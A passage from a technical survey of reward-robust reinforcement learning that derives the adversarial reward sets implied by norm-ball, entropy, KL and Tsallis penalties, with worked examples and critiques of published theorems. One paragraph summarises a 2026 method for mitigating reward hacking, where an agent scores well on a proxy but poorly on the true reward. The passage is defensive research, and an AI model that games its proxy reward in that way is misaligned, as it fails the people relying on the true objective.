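The agent never uses an action that is worth less than $v(s)$. With two actions, it randomizes only if the radius is larger than the gap between their values, which is 0.2 here. The first action has probability 0.767 at a radius of 0.3 and 0.571 at a radius of 1, and the two actions become equally likely in the limit as the radius grows. An entropy penalty, by contrast, gives every action a positive probability.

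The three-state example from earlier shows how the rule works over many steps. Suppose the rewards in each state may be off by up to 0.1 in Euclidean distance. At the start, $a_1$ is worth 0.54 more than $a_2$, so the agent always takes it. In $G$ and $B$ the two actions have the same effect, but the adversary can still lower one reward more than the other, so the agent picks each action with probability 1/2. Randomizing in these two states raises its guaranteed return from 2.79 to 2.93, compared with a nominal return of 3.79.

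### Other shapes

Changing the shape of the set changes the best policy, even when the radius and the nominal rewards stay the same. The table below keeps the rewards $(1, 0.8)$ and varies the set.

| Possible reward errors | Penalty | Best policy | Guaranteed reward | Adversarial rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0.8) |
| $\ell_1$ ball, radius 0.5 | $0.5\max_a\pi(a)$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.65 | (0.65, 0.65) |
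| $\ell_2$ ball, radius 0.5 | $0.5\,\lVert\pi\rVert_2$ | (0.647, 0.353) | 0.561 | (0.561, 0.561) |
| $\ell_\infty$ ball, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Up to 0.5 on the first action, 0.1 on the second | $0.5\pi(a_1)+0.1\pi(a_2)$ | (0, 1) | 0.7 | (0.5, 0.7) |

The $\ell_\infty$ ball lets the adversary lower every reward by the full 0.5. Its dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, which is 1 for any probability distribution, so the penalty is the same for every policy. This lowers the agent's guaranteed reward but doesn't change its optimal policy. Over many steps, this holds only if the radius is the same in every state. If some states have a larger radius, visiting them brings a larger penalty, and the agent may take a different route.

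An $\ell_\infty$ ball is a product of intervals, one for each action, so it is (s,a)-rectangular. With any such set, the adversary picks the lowest value of each reward regardless of the policy, which leaves an ordinary MDP with lower rewards. Unequal intervals can change which action is best, as the last row shows, but some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The $\ell_1$ ball limits the total change the adversary can make to the rewards. The penalty depends only on the probability of the most likely action, so when the radius passes 0.2, the best policy switches from always choosing the first action to choosing each of the two actions with equal probability.

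Geist and colleagues' theory of regularized MDPs requires a strongly convex penalty. The $\ell_2$ norm is strongly convex on probability distributions, but a constant penalty and $\max_a\pi(a)$ are not. Theorem 1 still holds for the sets that produce these two penalties, since it only equates two values, but the best policy may not be unique. With the $\ell_1$ ball and a radius of exactly 0.2, for example, every policy that chooses the first action at least half the time guarantees 0.8.

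These equal-radius balls add protection only through randomization. A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action, and that probability vector has dual norm 1 for any $\ell_p$ ball, so every deterministic policy incurs the same penalty in a given state. If the radius is the same in all states, the best deterministic policy for the robust problem is also the best policy for the nominal one.

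Grand-Clément notes that randomized policies may be hard to justify in fields such as healthcare, where a practitioner would have to explain why a random number generator helped to choose a treatment. In the $\ell_2$ example, requiring a deterministic policy lowers the guarantee from 0.561 to 0.5, and the agent would behave as if it had ignored the uncertainty.

### One budget for all states

An s-rectangular set lets the adversary use the full radius in every state at once. This is too pessimistic if the errors in different states are unlikely to all be at their worst together. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) put a single ball around the entire reward table, $\|r-r_0\|_p\le\rho_r$, with the transitions still known.

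The return is $\langle\mu, r\rangle$, so the same support-function argument applies, with the occupancy measure in place of the action probabilities:

$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = J(\pi,r_0) - \rho_r\,\|\mu_\pi\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

With a Euclidean ball, the adversary lowers each reward by $\rho_r\,\mu(s,a)/\|\mu\|_2$, so the reduction is largest for the state-action pairs that the agent visits most. With an $\ell_1$ ball, the adversary can apply the entire reduction to the most visited pair. With an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the limit applies to each reward separately, and the penalty is again constant.

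The s-rectangular penalty with the same radius in each state is $\rho_r\sum_s\|\mu(s,\cdot)\|_q$. In the Euclidean case, it can be larger than the penalty for a single budget shared across states by a factor of up to the square root of the number of states. If the agent spreads its time evenly over 100 states and uses the same action probabilities in each, the s-rectangular penalty is ten times as large.

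A shared budget also makes the best choice in one state depend on what happens in others. Suppose the agent moves, without discounting, from the state in the previous example, $A$, to a state $B$, where the only action has a nominal reward of 1 and ends the episode. With a separate Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 for each state, the best policy in $A$ is still $(0.647, 0.353)$, and the total guarantee is $0.561 + 0.5 = 1.061$.

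With one ball of radius 0.5 for both states, the penalty is

$$0.5\sqrt{x^2+(1-x)^2+1}.$$

The best policy in $A$ is now $(0.755, 0.245)$ and the guarantee is 1.313. The agent has no decision to make in $B$, but the adversary uses part of its budget to lower the reward there by 0.392. This leaves less for $A$, so the agent can favour the better action more strongly. Gadot and colleagues describe the coupled penalty as a push to spread visits over all state-action pairs. That description fits the formula, but here the coupled penalty makes the action choice less random than separate budgets do.

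Most of the gain in the guarantee comes from the smaller set rather than the new policy. The old policy $(0.647, 0.353)$ would already guarantee 1.308 against the shared budget.

Ordinary dynamic programming does not work for coupled sets. Gadot and colleagues prove that the robust Bellman operator, applied to a coupled set, returns the value for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. In the example, this smallest set is the pair of separate balls, so the operator returns 1.061 instead of 1.313.

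Inserting the new penalty into the operator does not repair it either, except when the policy is fixed. In that case, one can compute the occupancy measure, work out the adversarial rewards, and evaluate the policy as in an ordinary MDP. But value iteration also improves the policy in each state as it runs, and any such change alters the occupancy measure and therefore the penalty in every other state.

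The best policy also depends on where episodes start. Suppose only a quarter of the episodes start in $A$ and the rest start in $B$. The agent then visits $B$ four times as often as $A$, and the adversary concentrates on $B$ so heavily that the best policy in $A$ is to always take the first action. The policy switches to this when the ratio of visits to $B$ over visits to $A$ reaches about 2.3. With s-rectangular sets, by contrast, one policy is optimal from every starting state.

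Gadot and colleagues show that if the reward set is convex, closed and bounded, a stationary policy is still optimal, because any policy with memory visits the state-action pairs exactly as often as some stationary policy does. The maximum and the minimum can also be exchanged.

When rewards are uncertain, finding the best $\mu$ is a tractable convex optimization problem, because the possible occupancy measures form a polytope and the objective is a linear function of $\mu$ minus a convex one. When transitions are uncertain, even evaluating a fixed policy is strongly NP-hard for general convex sets of transition kernels, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

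### Penalties on visits in general

The ball is one case of a broader result. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, consider any objective $F(\mu)$ that is concave in the occupancy measure (and upper semicontinuous, a mild continuity condition), and prove that

$$\max_\mu F(\mu) = \min_{r'}\Big[\max_\mu\,\langle\mu,r'\rangle + (-F)^*(-r')\Big].$$

The adversary may choose any reward function $r'$, but incurs a penalty given by a convex conjugate. If $F$ is the nominal return minus $\rho_r\|\mu\|_q$, the penalty is zero inside the uncertainty ball and infinite outside it, which recovers the hard limit of Gadot and colleagues. The argument doesn't need rectangularity because it never splits the problem by state.

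Their theorem is about the optimum, but the proof begins by writing $F(\mu)$ as a minimum over rewards. This step holds for every $\mu$, so each policy's penalized return equals its worst case against an adversary who is penalized for changing the rewards.

Husain and colleagues also prove that the policy which maximizes $F$ is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversarial reward. They call this striking, but it does little to distinguish that policy from others. In the one-state example, the adversarial reward is 0.561 for both actions, so every policy is optimal for that reward.

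This is typical. If the price never falls when the adversary cuts rewards further, they show that an optimal adversarial reward has the form

$$r'(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

for some function $V$. Adding the discounted value of the next state gives $V(s)$ whatever the action, so the agent is indifferent in every state. An agent trained on this reward would have no reason to find the robust policy.

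More recent work uses a coupled set to address reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy reward but badly on the true one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation $c$ over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. The adversary may pick any true reward with that correlation and a given mean and variance.

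Rescale the proxy $\hat r$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, do the same for the true reward, and let $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ sum to 1. Every candidate for the true reward is then $c\,\hat r + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,w$, where $w$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary only controls $w$. Choosing the worst one gives

$$J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = c\,\langle\mu,\hat r\rangle - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \langle\mu,\hat r\rangle^2}.$$

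The $\chi^2$ divergence, $\sum\mu_{\text{ref}}(\mu/\mu_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$, measures how much the agent's visits differ from those of the reference policy. Subtracting the squared proxy return removes the part of this difference that the proxy accounts for, so the penalty applies only to the rest.

Let the reference policy visit three state-action pairs equally often, with proxy rewards $(1.225, 0, -1.225)$ that have a correlation of 0.5 with the true rewards. An agent that always chooses the pair with the highest proxy reward has a proxy return of 1.225, but its guaranteed true return is 0, no better than the reference policy. Visiting the pairs with frequencies $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$ gives a proxy return of 0.816 and the highest possible guaranteed true return, 0.408.

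The guarantee covers only pairs that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. Across five test environments, Liu and colleagues' methods had better worst-case returns than a method that penalizes the $\chi^2$ divergence without the correction, as expected, since they optimize for the worst case. Liu and colleagues also report higher average rewards and lower variance over a large range of correlations, which is better evidence that the pessimism is useful.

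### The gradient of the robust return

In large problems, agents usually improve a policy by taking small steps along the gradient of the return. The ordinary policy gradient theorem gives this direction as the average of $\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\,q(s,a)$ over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, where $q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy.

The robust return is a minimum over rewards, which seems to complicate matters, because a change in the policy also changes the adversary's choice. But that choice already minimizes the return, so to first order a small shift in it has no effect. The gradient is therefore the ordinary one, computed as if the reward were frozen at its current worst case. For Euclidean balls in each state, Derman and colleagues obtain

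$$\nabla J_{\text{rob}}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\Big[q(s,a) - \rho_r\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\|\pi_s\|_2}\Big],$$

where $q$ is the nominal reward plus the discounted robust value of the next state. The last term is the adversary's cut.

In the one-state example, when the policy takes each action with probability 0.5, the brackets are 0.646 and 0.446, so the gradient raises the probability of the first action. When the agent always takes the first action, the brackets are 0.5 and 0.8, and the gradient lowers that probability. At the policy $(0.647, 0.353)$, both brackets are 0.561 and the gradient is zero. The adversary's cut has to be recomputed after every step, because an agent that kept training against the rewards $(0.646, 0.446)$ would end up always taking the first action, and its guarantee would fall from 0.546 to 0.5.

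The adversary's choice of rewards doesn't affect which states the agent visits, so every quantity in the formula refers to the nominal transitions. The agent can therefore collect experience in the nominal model, compute the cut from its formula and subtract it. Derman and colleagues contrast this with earlier robust methods that drew samples from every model in the uncertainty set and updated the policy on the worst outcome. Those methods need a finite uncertainty set, whereas a ball has infinitely many members.

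The argument fails for uncertain transitions, where the worst-case model sends the agent to different states. The penalty then contains the value function, so their gradients depend on each other. Derman and colleagues leave that case open.

For a single budget across all states, the gradient has the same form, but the cut depends on the whole occupancy measure, which the agent has to estimate. Gadot and colleagues estimate it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the equation that links each state's visits to those of its predecessors. They prove that gradient ascent converges to the best robust policy if $p$ is strictly between 1 and infinity, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps. The $\ell_1$ ball is excluded because its penalty, the largest visit frequency, has kinks where the most visited state-action pair changes.

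Their experiments compare the two kinds of set on a small random MDP. At test time they drew 1,000 reward functions from a Gaussian with errors correlated across states, and averaged the returns in the worst 5% of cases. The policy trained with one shared budget did better than the one trained with separate budgets, and its performance depended less on the choice of radius. Because the test errors were correlated by design, this shows only that a shared budget helps when errors are correlated.

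Gadot and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on two control tasks, a car climbing a hill and a simulated four-legged robot, with a penalized region that varied at test time. This version outperformed both a standard algorithm and one trained on many randomly altered rewards when the region differed a lot from the one in training. But it also beat the standard algorithm on the unaltered reward. Gadot and colleagues point to earlier work in which regularization improved average performance, so at least part of the advantage may not come from robustness.

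## Entropy and KL penalties as an adversary that edits rewards

The norm-ball results start with a set of possible reward errors and derive a penalty from it. In most reinforcement learning, engineers first add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to encourage exploration or keep training stable, and may only later ask which reward errors it protects against.

### The set behind a KL penalty

Take a single state, a reference policy $\pi_0$ and a temperature $\tau$. The adversary replaces each reward $r(a)$ with $r(a)-\Delta r(a)$, so a positive $\Delta r$ is a cut and a negative one is a raise. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL penalty gives the adversary the budget

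$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}\;\le\;1.$$

For example, if the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and $\tau=1$, the adversary can cut one action's reward by 0.5 only if it raises the other's by at least 1.046.

A change of variables makes the worst case easy to find. Let $q(a)=\pi_0(a)e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}$. The budget now requires only that the numbers $q(a)$ add up to at most 1, and an adversary who wants to do damage will use all of it, so $q$ is a probability distribution over actions. The adversary is in effect forecasting what the agent will do, and the cut to each action is $\tau\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$. Averaged over the agent's policy $\pi$, the cut is

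$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta r(a)=\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q)\big].$$

The second divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=\pi$. The best forecast is therefore the agent's actual policy, which gives the worst-case change

$$\Delta r_\pi(a)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

and an average cut of $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The worst-case payoff equals the KL-penalized payoff for every policy, not only the best one. With known transitions the same holds over many steps, as it does for norm balls.

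Suppose the rewards are $(2,1)$, $\tau=1$ and the reference is uniform. The best policy is $(0.731, 0.269)$. The adversary cuts the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620, so that both actions pay 1.620. Always choosing the first action guarantees only 1.307, and a fair coin guarantees 1.5. (Against the deterministic policy the adversary approaches 1.307 without quite reaching it, by raising the unused reward further and further.)

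Because the exponential is convex, the budget implies $\sum_a\pi_0(a)\Delta r(a)\le 0$, so no reward function in the adversary's set lowers the reference policy's expected reward. An error that lowers every reward in a state by 0.1 is therefore outside the set, and a KL penalty offers no guarantee against it. The adversary also cannot cut any one reward by more than $\tau\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(a)}$. With four equally likely actions, this limit is $1.39\tau$. With an uneven reference, as in the KL-penalized training of language models, it is $0.01\tau$ for an action that the reference policy takes 99% of the time and $4.6\tau$ for one that it takes 1% of the time.

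The temperature $\tau$ changes both the shape and size of the adversary's reward set. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the adversary can do little except raise rewards. As $\tau$ grows, the set approaches the collection of all rewards under which the reference policy does at least as well as it did under the original rewards, and the agent's best response approaches the reference policy.

A KL penalty can also apply to the occupancy measure instead of the policy. The adversary's constraint is then a single sum over all state-action pairs, weighted by a reference distribution of visits, so the adversary can lower rewards less in one state in order to lower them more in another. This constraint is the KL counterpart of a norm ball around the whole reward table.

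### Where the argument came from

The idea that an opponent forecasts the agent's action comes from statistics. The entropy of a distribution is the lowest average loss a forecaster can achieve when the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the outcome. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) used this kind of link to connect maximizing entropy with minimizing worst-case expected loss. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) calls its result on robustness to reward changes a simple extension of that work and of a later paper by Ziebart and colleagues.

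Ortega and Lee (2014) applied the adversarial interpretation to a one-step choice with a KL penalty. They derived the worst-case reward changes and noticed that these leave the agent indifferent between its actions. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Ortega and Lee did not describe the set of rewards the adversary may choose from.

The theorem of Husain and colleagues, in which the adversary pays a price instead of obeying a limit, extended the argument to many steps and to any convex penalty. For soft actor-critic, a widely used MaxEnt algorithm whose penalty is a KL divergence from the uniform policy $U$ (up to a constant), the price is

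$$\tau\,\max_s\Big[\sum_a U(a)\,e^{\Delta r(s,a)/\tau}-1\Big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which the adversary exceeds the budget in state $s$, and only the worst state counts.

Penalizing the adversary for changing rewards leads to the same worst case here as limiting its changes. Suppose that in a one-step problem with $\tau=1$ the adversary's changes are exactly at the limit. If it cuts every reward by a further 0.1, the agent loses 0.1, but the penalty rises by $e^{0.1}-1\approx0.105$. If it instead raises every reward by 0.1, the penalty falls by only 0.095, while the agent gains 0.1. The adversary therefore does best exactly at the limit, where the penalty is zero. Brekelmans and colleagues prove the general version, which replaces the penalty with a set of allowed reward changes.

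The theory also lets us interpret errors in value estimates as changes to the reward. Q-learning estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action by trying to satisfy the Bellman equation, which in practice holds only approximately. An estimate that violates the equation by some amount at a state-action pair satisfies it exactly if the reward there is changed by that amount. Husain and colleagues use this to prove that maximizing a penalized return is equivalent to finding a $Q$ with low values at the starting states and low adversary penalties for its violations. When the return has a KL penalty, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of a violation in one direction and levels off in the other, unlike the squared error that Q-learning usually minimizes.

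### Why the agent becomes indifferent

At the optimum, the worst-case reward change has a familiar meaning. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the reward of an action plus the discounted value of the next state, under the KL-penalized objective. The best value and policy are

$$V(s)=\tau\log\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau},\qquad \pi^*(a|s)=\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\tau}.$$

Taking logarithms in the second formula gives $\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The left side is the adversary's cut, and the right side is the advantage function, which measures how far an action's value exceeds the state's value $V(s)$. The adversary removes exactly the advantage of every action, leaving each with value $V(s)$. As with the Euclidean ball, neither the agent nor the adversary can then gain from a change. If one action were still better, the agent would move probability towards it and the adversary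 would cut it further.

In the three-state example, $a_1$ is worth 0.54 more than $a_2$ at the start, entirely because of the states it leads to. With $\tau=0.5$ and a uniform reference, the agent chooses $a_1$ with probability 0.746. The adversary edits only immediate rewards, lowering the reward for $a_1$ by 0.200 and raising the reward for $a_2$ by 0.340, which cancels the 0.54 difference in future value. The agent's guaranteed return is 2.73, while its return under the original rewards is 3.07.

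Indifference fails for policies that are not optimal. A fair coin in the one-step example has a KL penalty of zero, so the adversary's worst choice is to leave the rewards at $(2,1)$, and the agent can gain by choosing the first action more often. Checking for indifference is therefore a test of whether a policy is optimal. Writing it out gives

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}=V(s)\quad\text{for every action},$$

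which earlier work on algorithms had called path consistency. Some learning methods train a policy and a value function together by minimizing the squared difference between the two sides.

Brekelmans and colleagues plot the adversary's edits in a small grid world. The agent gets 5 for picking up a reward pill, loses 1 for stepping into water and gets nothing otherwise, with $\gamma=0.99$. They trained policies by tabular Q-learning at several strengths of KL penalty. In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, towards the goal, and raises the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water. A strong penalty leads to large edits and a low penalized return, while a weak one leads to small edits and nearly deterministic behavior. In every state, the edited values of the actions were equal, which confirms that the policies were optimal.

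The experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test the policies on rewards that differ from those in training. With four moves and a uniform reference, the adversary can cut a reward by at most $1.39\tau$, so it could cancel the pill's reward of 5 only if $\tau$ were above 3.6.

### Is the training reward in the set?

Adding the entropy bonus of MaxEnt RL to the reward is the same as subtracting a KL penalty to the uniform policy and adding a constant $\tau\log n$ at each step, where $n$ is the number of actions. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best if every state has the same number of actions and episodes have a fixed length.

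It does affect the adversary's set. Repeating the derivation with 1 in place of $\pi_0(a)$ gives the budget $\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)/\tau}\le 1$. No term can exceed 1, so the adversary can't cut any reward and can only choose how much to raise each one. For the rewards $(2,1)$ at $\tau=1$, the two versions compare as follows.

| | Shannon entropy bonus | KL penalty to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.731, 0.269) |
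| Adversary's change to the rewards | +0.313, +1.313 | −0.380, +0.620 |
| Adversarial rewards | (2.313, 2.313) | (1.620, 1.620) |
| Budget used by the original rewards | 2 | 1 |
| Original rewards in the set? | No | Yes |

Eysenbach and Levine use the entropy version and warn that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on. In an appendix, they also conclude that a higher temperature makes the policy less robust because it shrinks the set. Brekelmans and colleagues dispute both claims.

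The entropy and KL versions give the same policy but different lower bounds on its return. Under the original rewards, the policy $(0.731, 0.269)$ earns 1.731. The entropy version guarantees at least 2.313 on every reward function in its set, so the set can't contain the original rewards. The KL version guarantees at least 1.620, which the original rewards satisfy. Eysenbach and Levine's statement is therefore correct for the bound they chose, but that bound includes a bonus for randomness that the policy would not earn under any reward function near the original.

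The KL version is the useful one for judging whether a policy still performs adequately when its training reward is slightly wrong. Suppose the true rewards are $(1.5, 2.1)$, which are inside the KL set. The policy then earns 1.661, which is above the guaranteed 1.620, while always choosing the first action would earn 1.5.

The constant $\tau\log n$ also explains the claim about temperature. Any set of reward changes that meets the KL budget at one temperature also meets it at a higher one, so the KL set grows with temperature. The entropy bonus adds $\tau\log n$ to the guaranteed value, and this term also grows with temperature. At $\tau=2$ the guaranteed value is 2.948 with the entropy bonus and 1.562 with the KL penalty. Fewer reward functions allow the agent to reach the higher value, so the entropy set shrinks even though the agent behaves more cautiously. A second plot in Eysenbach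 and Levine's appendix compares sets that must all contain a given reward, and those sets are larger at higher temperatures. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this plot matches theirs.

Continuous actions give another reason to prefer the KL version, because the KL set doesn't depend on the units used to measure actions. The sum becomes an integral over actions, and the original reward belongs to the entropy set only if the range of actions has a length of at most 1. A robot arm with a range of half a metre meets this condition in metres (0.5) but not in millimetres (500).

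The constant also changes behaviour if some states have more actions than others. Suppose an agent can stop and receive a reward of 1, or continue to a state with eight actions that all have reward 0. With the entropy bonus at $\tau=1$, continuing is worth $\log 8 = 2.08$, and the agent stops with probability 0.254. With a KL penalty to the uniform policy in each state, continuing is worth 0, and the agent stops with probability 0.731.

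*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a practical problem for agents that build proteins or molecules piece by piece. The entropy bonus for a huge number of mediocre objects can outweigh the reward of an excellent one. The KL penalty has the opposite weakness. If one of eight actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the state's value is only 0.195, so a good object that takes many specific choices to reach adds little to the value of the starting state.

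### The budget in Eysenbach and Levine's theorem

Theorem 4.1 in Eysenbach and Levine states the entropy result for many steps, at $\tau=1$. For a policy that gives every action positive probability, it defines the set of rewards $\tilde r$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\varepsilon,$$

and claims that for some $\varepsilon>0$ the worst expected return over this set equals the MaxEnt objective.

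The equality fails for any positive $\varepsilon$. The following calculation is not in their paper. In one step, for any change $\Delta r$,

$$\langle\pi,\Delta r\rangle\le\log\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)}-\mathcal H(\pi)\le\varepsilon-\mathcal H(\pi),$$

and the adversary can reach this bound. The worst-case payoff is therefore $\langle\pi,r\rangle+\mathcal H(\pi)-\varepsilon$, which is the MaxEnt value minus the budget. With rewards $(2,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the best policy guarantees 2.213 instead of 2.313. Exact equality needs $\varepsilon=0$. The same subtraction applies over many steps, because the budget limits the total.

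The proof in their appendix replaces the constraint on the adversary with a penalty. Both problems have the same worst-case reward, but the value of the penalized problem also includes the penalty, which equals $\varepsilon$ at the solution. The proof requires only $\varepsilon\ge0$, so the theorem holds once its statement allows $\varepsilon=0$.

The damage is small because a fixed $\varepsilon$ lowers every policy's guarantee by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The budget also bears on the dispute over the training reward, because the set contains the original reward only when the budget is at least $\log n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of actions. With two actions and $\varepsilon=\log 2$, the condition $\log\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)}\le\log 2$ is the KL budget for a uniform reference, so the entropy and KL sets belong to one family. The worst case at this budget is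 $2.313-0.693=1.620$.

One of their worked examples shows how large a change this budget allows. An agent chooses a number between −10 and 10 and receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from a desired action. The adversary halves the weight of the penalty and moves the desired action by $\Delta a$. If the desired action is well inside the range, evaluating the integral over actions gives the constraint $\Delta a^2+\tfrac12\log(2\pi)\le\varepsilon$. (Their formula has an extra $\log 20$ on the left, which appears to be a mistake.) With $\varepsilon=0$, no shift is in the set. With $\varepsilon=\log 20$, the KL budget for a uniform reference on this interval, the set includes shifts of up to 1.44.

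Eysenbach and Levine also tested reward robustness on four continuous control tasks from OpenAI Gym, using five random seeds. They compared MaxEnt RL with standard RL, which trains a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and with fictitious play, which trains standard RL against adversarially chosen rewards. Both MaxEnt RL and standard RL achieved high ordinary reward, but only MaxEnt RL did well on the worst-case reward.

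This test is weaker evidence than it seems because it scored each method on essentially the objective that MaxEnt RL maximizes. The worst-case reward was $r(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$, and its average over the agent's actions is the expected reward plus the entropy. The test shows that the algorithm can optimize its own objective on realistic tasks, and that ordinary training doesn't do so by accident. It provides little evidence about how the algorithm performs when rewards are wrong for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a faulty sensor or a badly chosen weight.

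### Can any penalty be called robustness?

The worst-case reward in that test depends on the policy, so a sceptic could object that the equivalence is true by definition. If the set of possible rewards may depend on the policy, then for any penalty $\Omega$ we can let the set for policy $\pi$ contain only the reward function $r-\Omega(\pi)$. The worst case over that set is the penalized payoff, so any penalty would count as robustness.

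This would even work for a penalty on randomness, $\Omega=+\tau\mathcal H$, which pushes the agent towards deterministic choices. If both a penalty and its opposite count as protection against uncertain rewards, then calling a penalty "protection" is uninformative.

Some published sets come close to this construction. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Derman and colleagues associate the KL penalty with a set in which every reward may rise without limit but may fall by at most $\tau\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$. (Brekelmans and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, which would allow unlimited cuts.) The penalized return does equal the worst-case return over this set, but the limit on each cut is the worst-case change itself, which depends on the policy. Two policies therefore face different adversaries, so comparing their guarantees doesn't show which would do better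 against the same uncertainty.

The objection fails for the KL budget, because $\pi$ doesn't appear in it. Only the adversary's choice within the set depends on the policy, as in any robust problem. The set in Eysenbach and Levine's Theorem 4.1 does depend on the policy, because its limit applies to an average over the states that the policy visits. But at $\varepsilon=0$ the worst-case reward satisfies the limit in every state separately, so replacing their set with the fixed one, $\sum_a e^{\Delta r(s,a)}\le1$ in every state, doesn't change any policy's guarantee.

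A fixed set exists for many other penalties too. For a penalty $\Omega$ on the action probabilities in a state, allow every change that satisfies

$$\langle\pi',\Delta r\rangle\le\Omega(\pi')\quad\text{for all policies }\pi'.$$

By construction, no member of this set lowers a policy's expected reward by more than the policy's penalty. If $\Omega$ is convex, some member lowers it by exactly the penalty, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. A convex function has a supporting plane at each point $\pi$, which touches the function there and never rises above it. Since probabilities add up to 1, the plane can be written as $\langle\pi',\Delta r\rangle$ for some $\Delta r$, and that $\Delta r$ is the adversary's most damaging choice against $\pi$. For the KL penalty, the condition for membership in the set reduces to the budget at the start of this section.

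Convexity is also necessary. With a fixed set of rewards, the worst-case payoff is a minimum of functions that are linear in $\pi$, so the penalty for mixing two policies is at most the average of their penalties. The penalty on randomness violates this bound. At $\tau=1$, it would be 0 for each deterministic policy but 0.693 for a fair coin flip between two of them, so no fixed set of rewards produces it.

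The argument needs a few conditions:

- The transitions are known, and the penalty is a continuous, convex function of the action probabilities.
- The penalty in a state depends on nothing else, such as the agent's value estimates or its behaviour in other states.
- The adversary's choices are s-rectangular.

The resulting set is closed and convex but has no upper limit on rewards. Derman and colleagues' theorem, as Jiralerspong and colleagues restate it, requires the reward changes to lie between $-R$ and $R$ for some number $R$. Capping the reward increases solves this problem for most purposes. With a KL penalty and a cap of $C$, the equality still holds for every policy that gives each action a probability of at least $\pi_0(a)e^{-C/\tau}$. If rewards are bounded, these policies include the optimal one when the cap is large enough.

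### Tsallis entropy and mixed penalties

For any convex penalty, the adversary's fixed set of rewards contains the original reward exactly when the penalty is never negative, and the largest cut the adversary can make to one action's reward equals the penalty on always choosing that action.

Tsallis entropy is a family of measures of randomness with an order $\alpha$, and Shannon entropy is the case $\alpha=1$. At order 2, Tsallis entropy is $1-\sum_a\pi(a)^2$. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that with a Tsallis bonus of order between 0 and 1, the worst-case changes never lower a reward, but they say they can't guarantee this for other orders. The second rule extends the result to every positive order, because Tsallis entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and so the largest possible cut to a reward is also zero.

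As with Shannon entropy, adding a reference policy fixes the problem. The corresponding penalty of order 2 is $\frac{\tau}{2}\big[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}-1\big]$, from the family of $\alpha$-divergences. With rewards $(2,1)$, $\tau=1$ and a uniform reference, the best policy is $(0.75, 0.25)$. The adversary cuts the first reward by 0.375 and raises the second by 0.625, so both become 1.625. This is close to the KL result, but the adversary can cut a single reward by at most 0.5, compared with 0.693 under KL.

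The larger difference appears at low temperatures, where the order-2 penalty lets the agent drop an action. With two actions and a uniform reference, it does so when their values differ by at least $2\tau$. Brekelmans and colleagues work through an example with rewards $(1.1, 0.8)$ and $\tau=0.1$. The agent always takes the first action, but the 0.05 penalty for a deterministic policy reduces its guaranteed reward from 1.1 to 1.05. The worst-case rewards in their solution are 1.05 and 0.95.

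The agent is no longer indifferent, but neither side can gain from a change, because the agent needs to be indifferent only between the actions it uses, and an unused action may be worse. Any value from 0.95 to 1.05 for the second reward satisfies the adversary's budget and gives the agent no reason to switch.

Jiralerspong and colleagues propose a penalty between the Shannon and KL versions to balance the two weaknesses they found. With weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 (they write q) and a reference distribution $d$, it is

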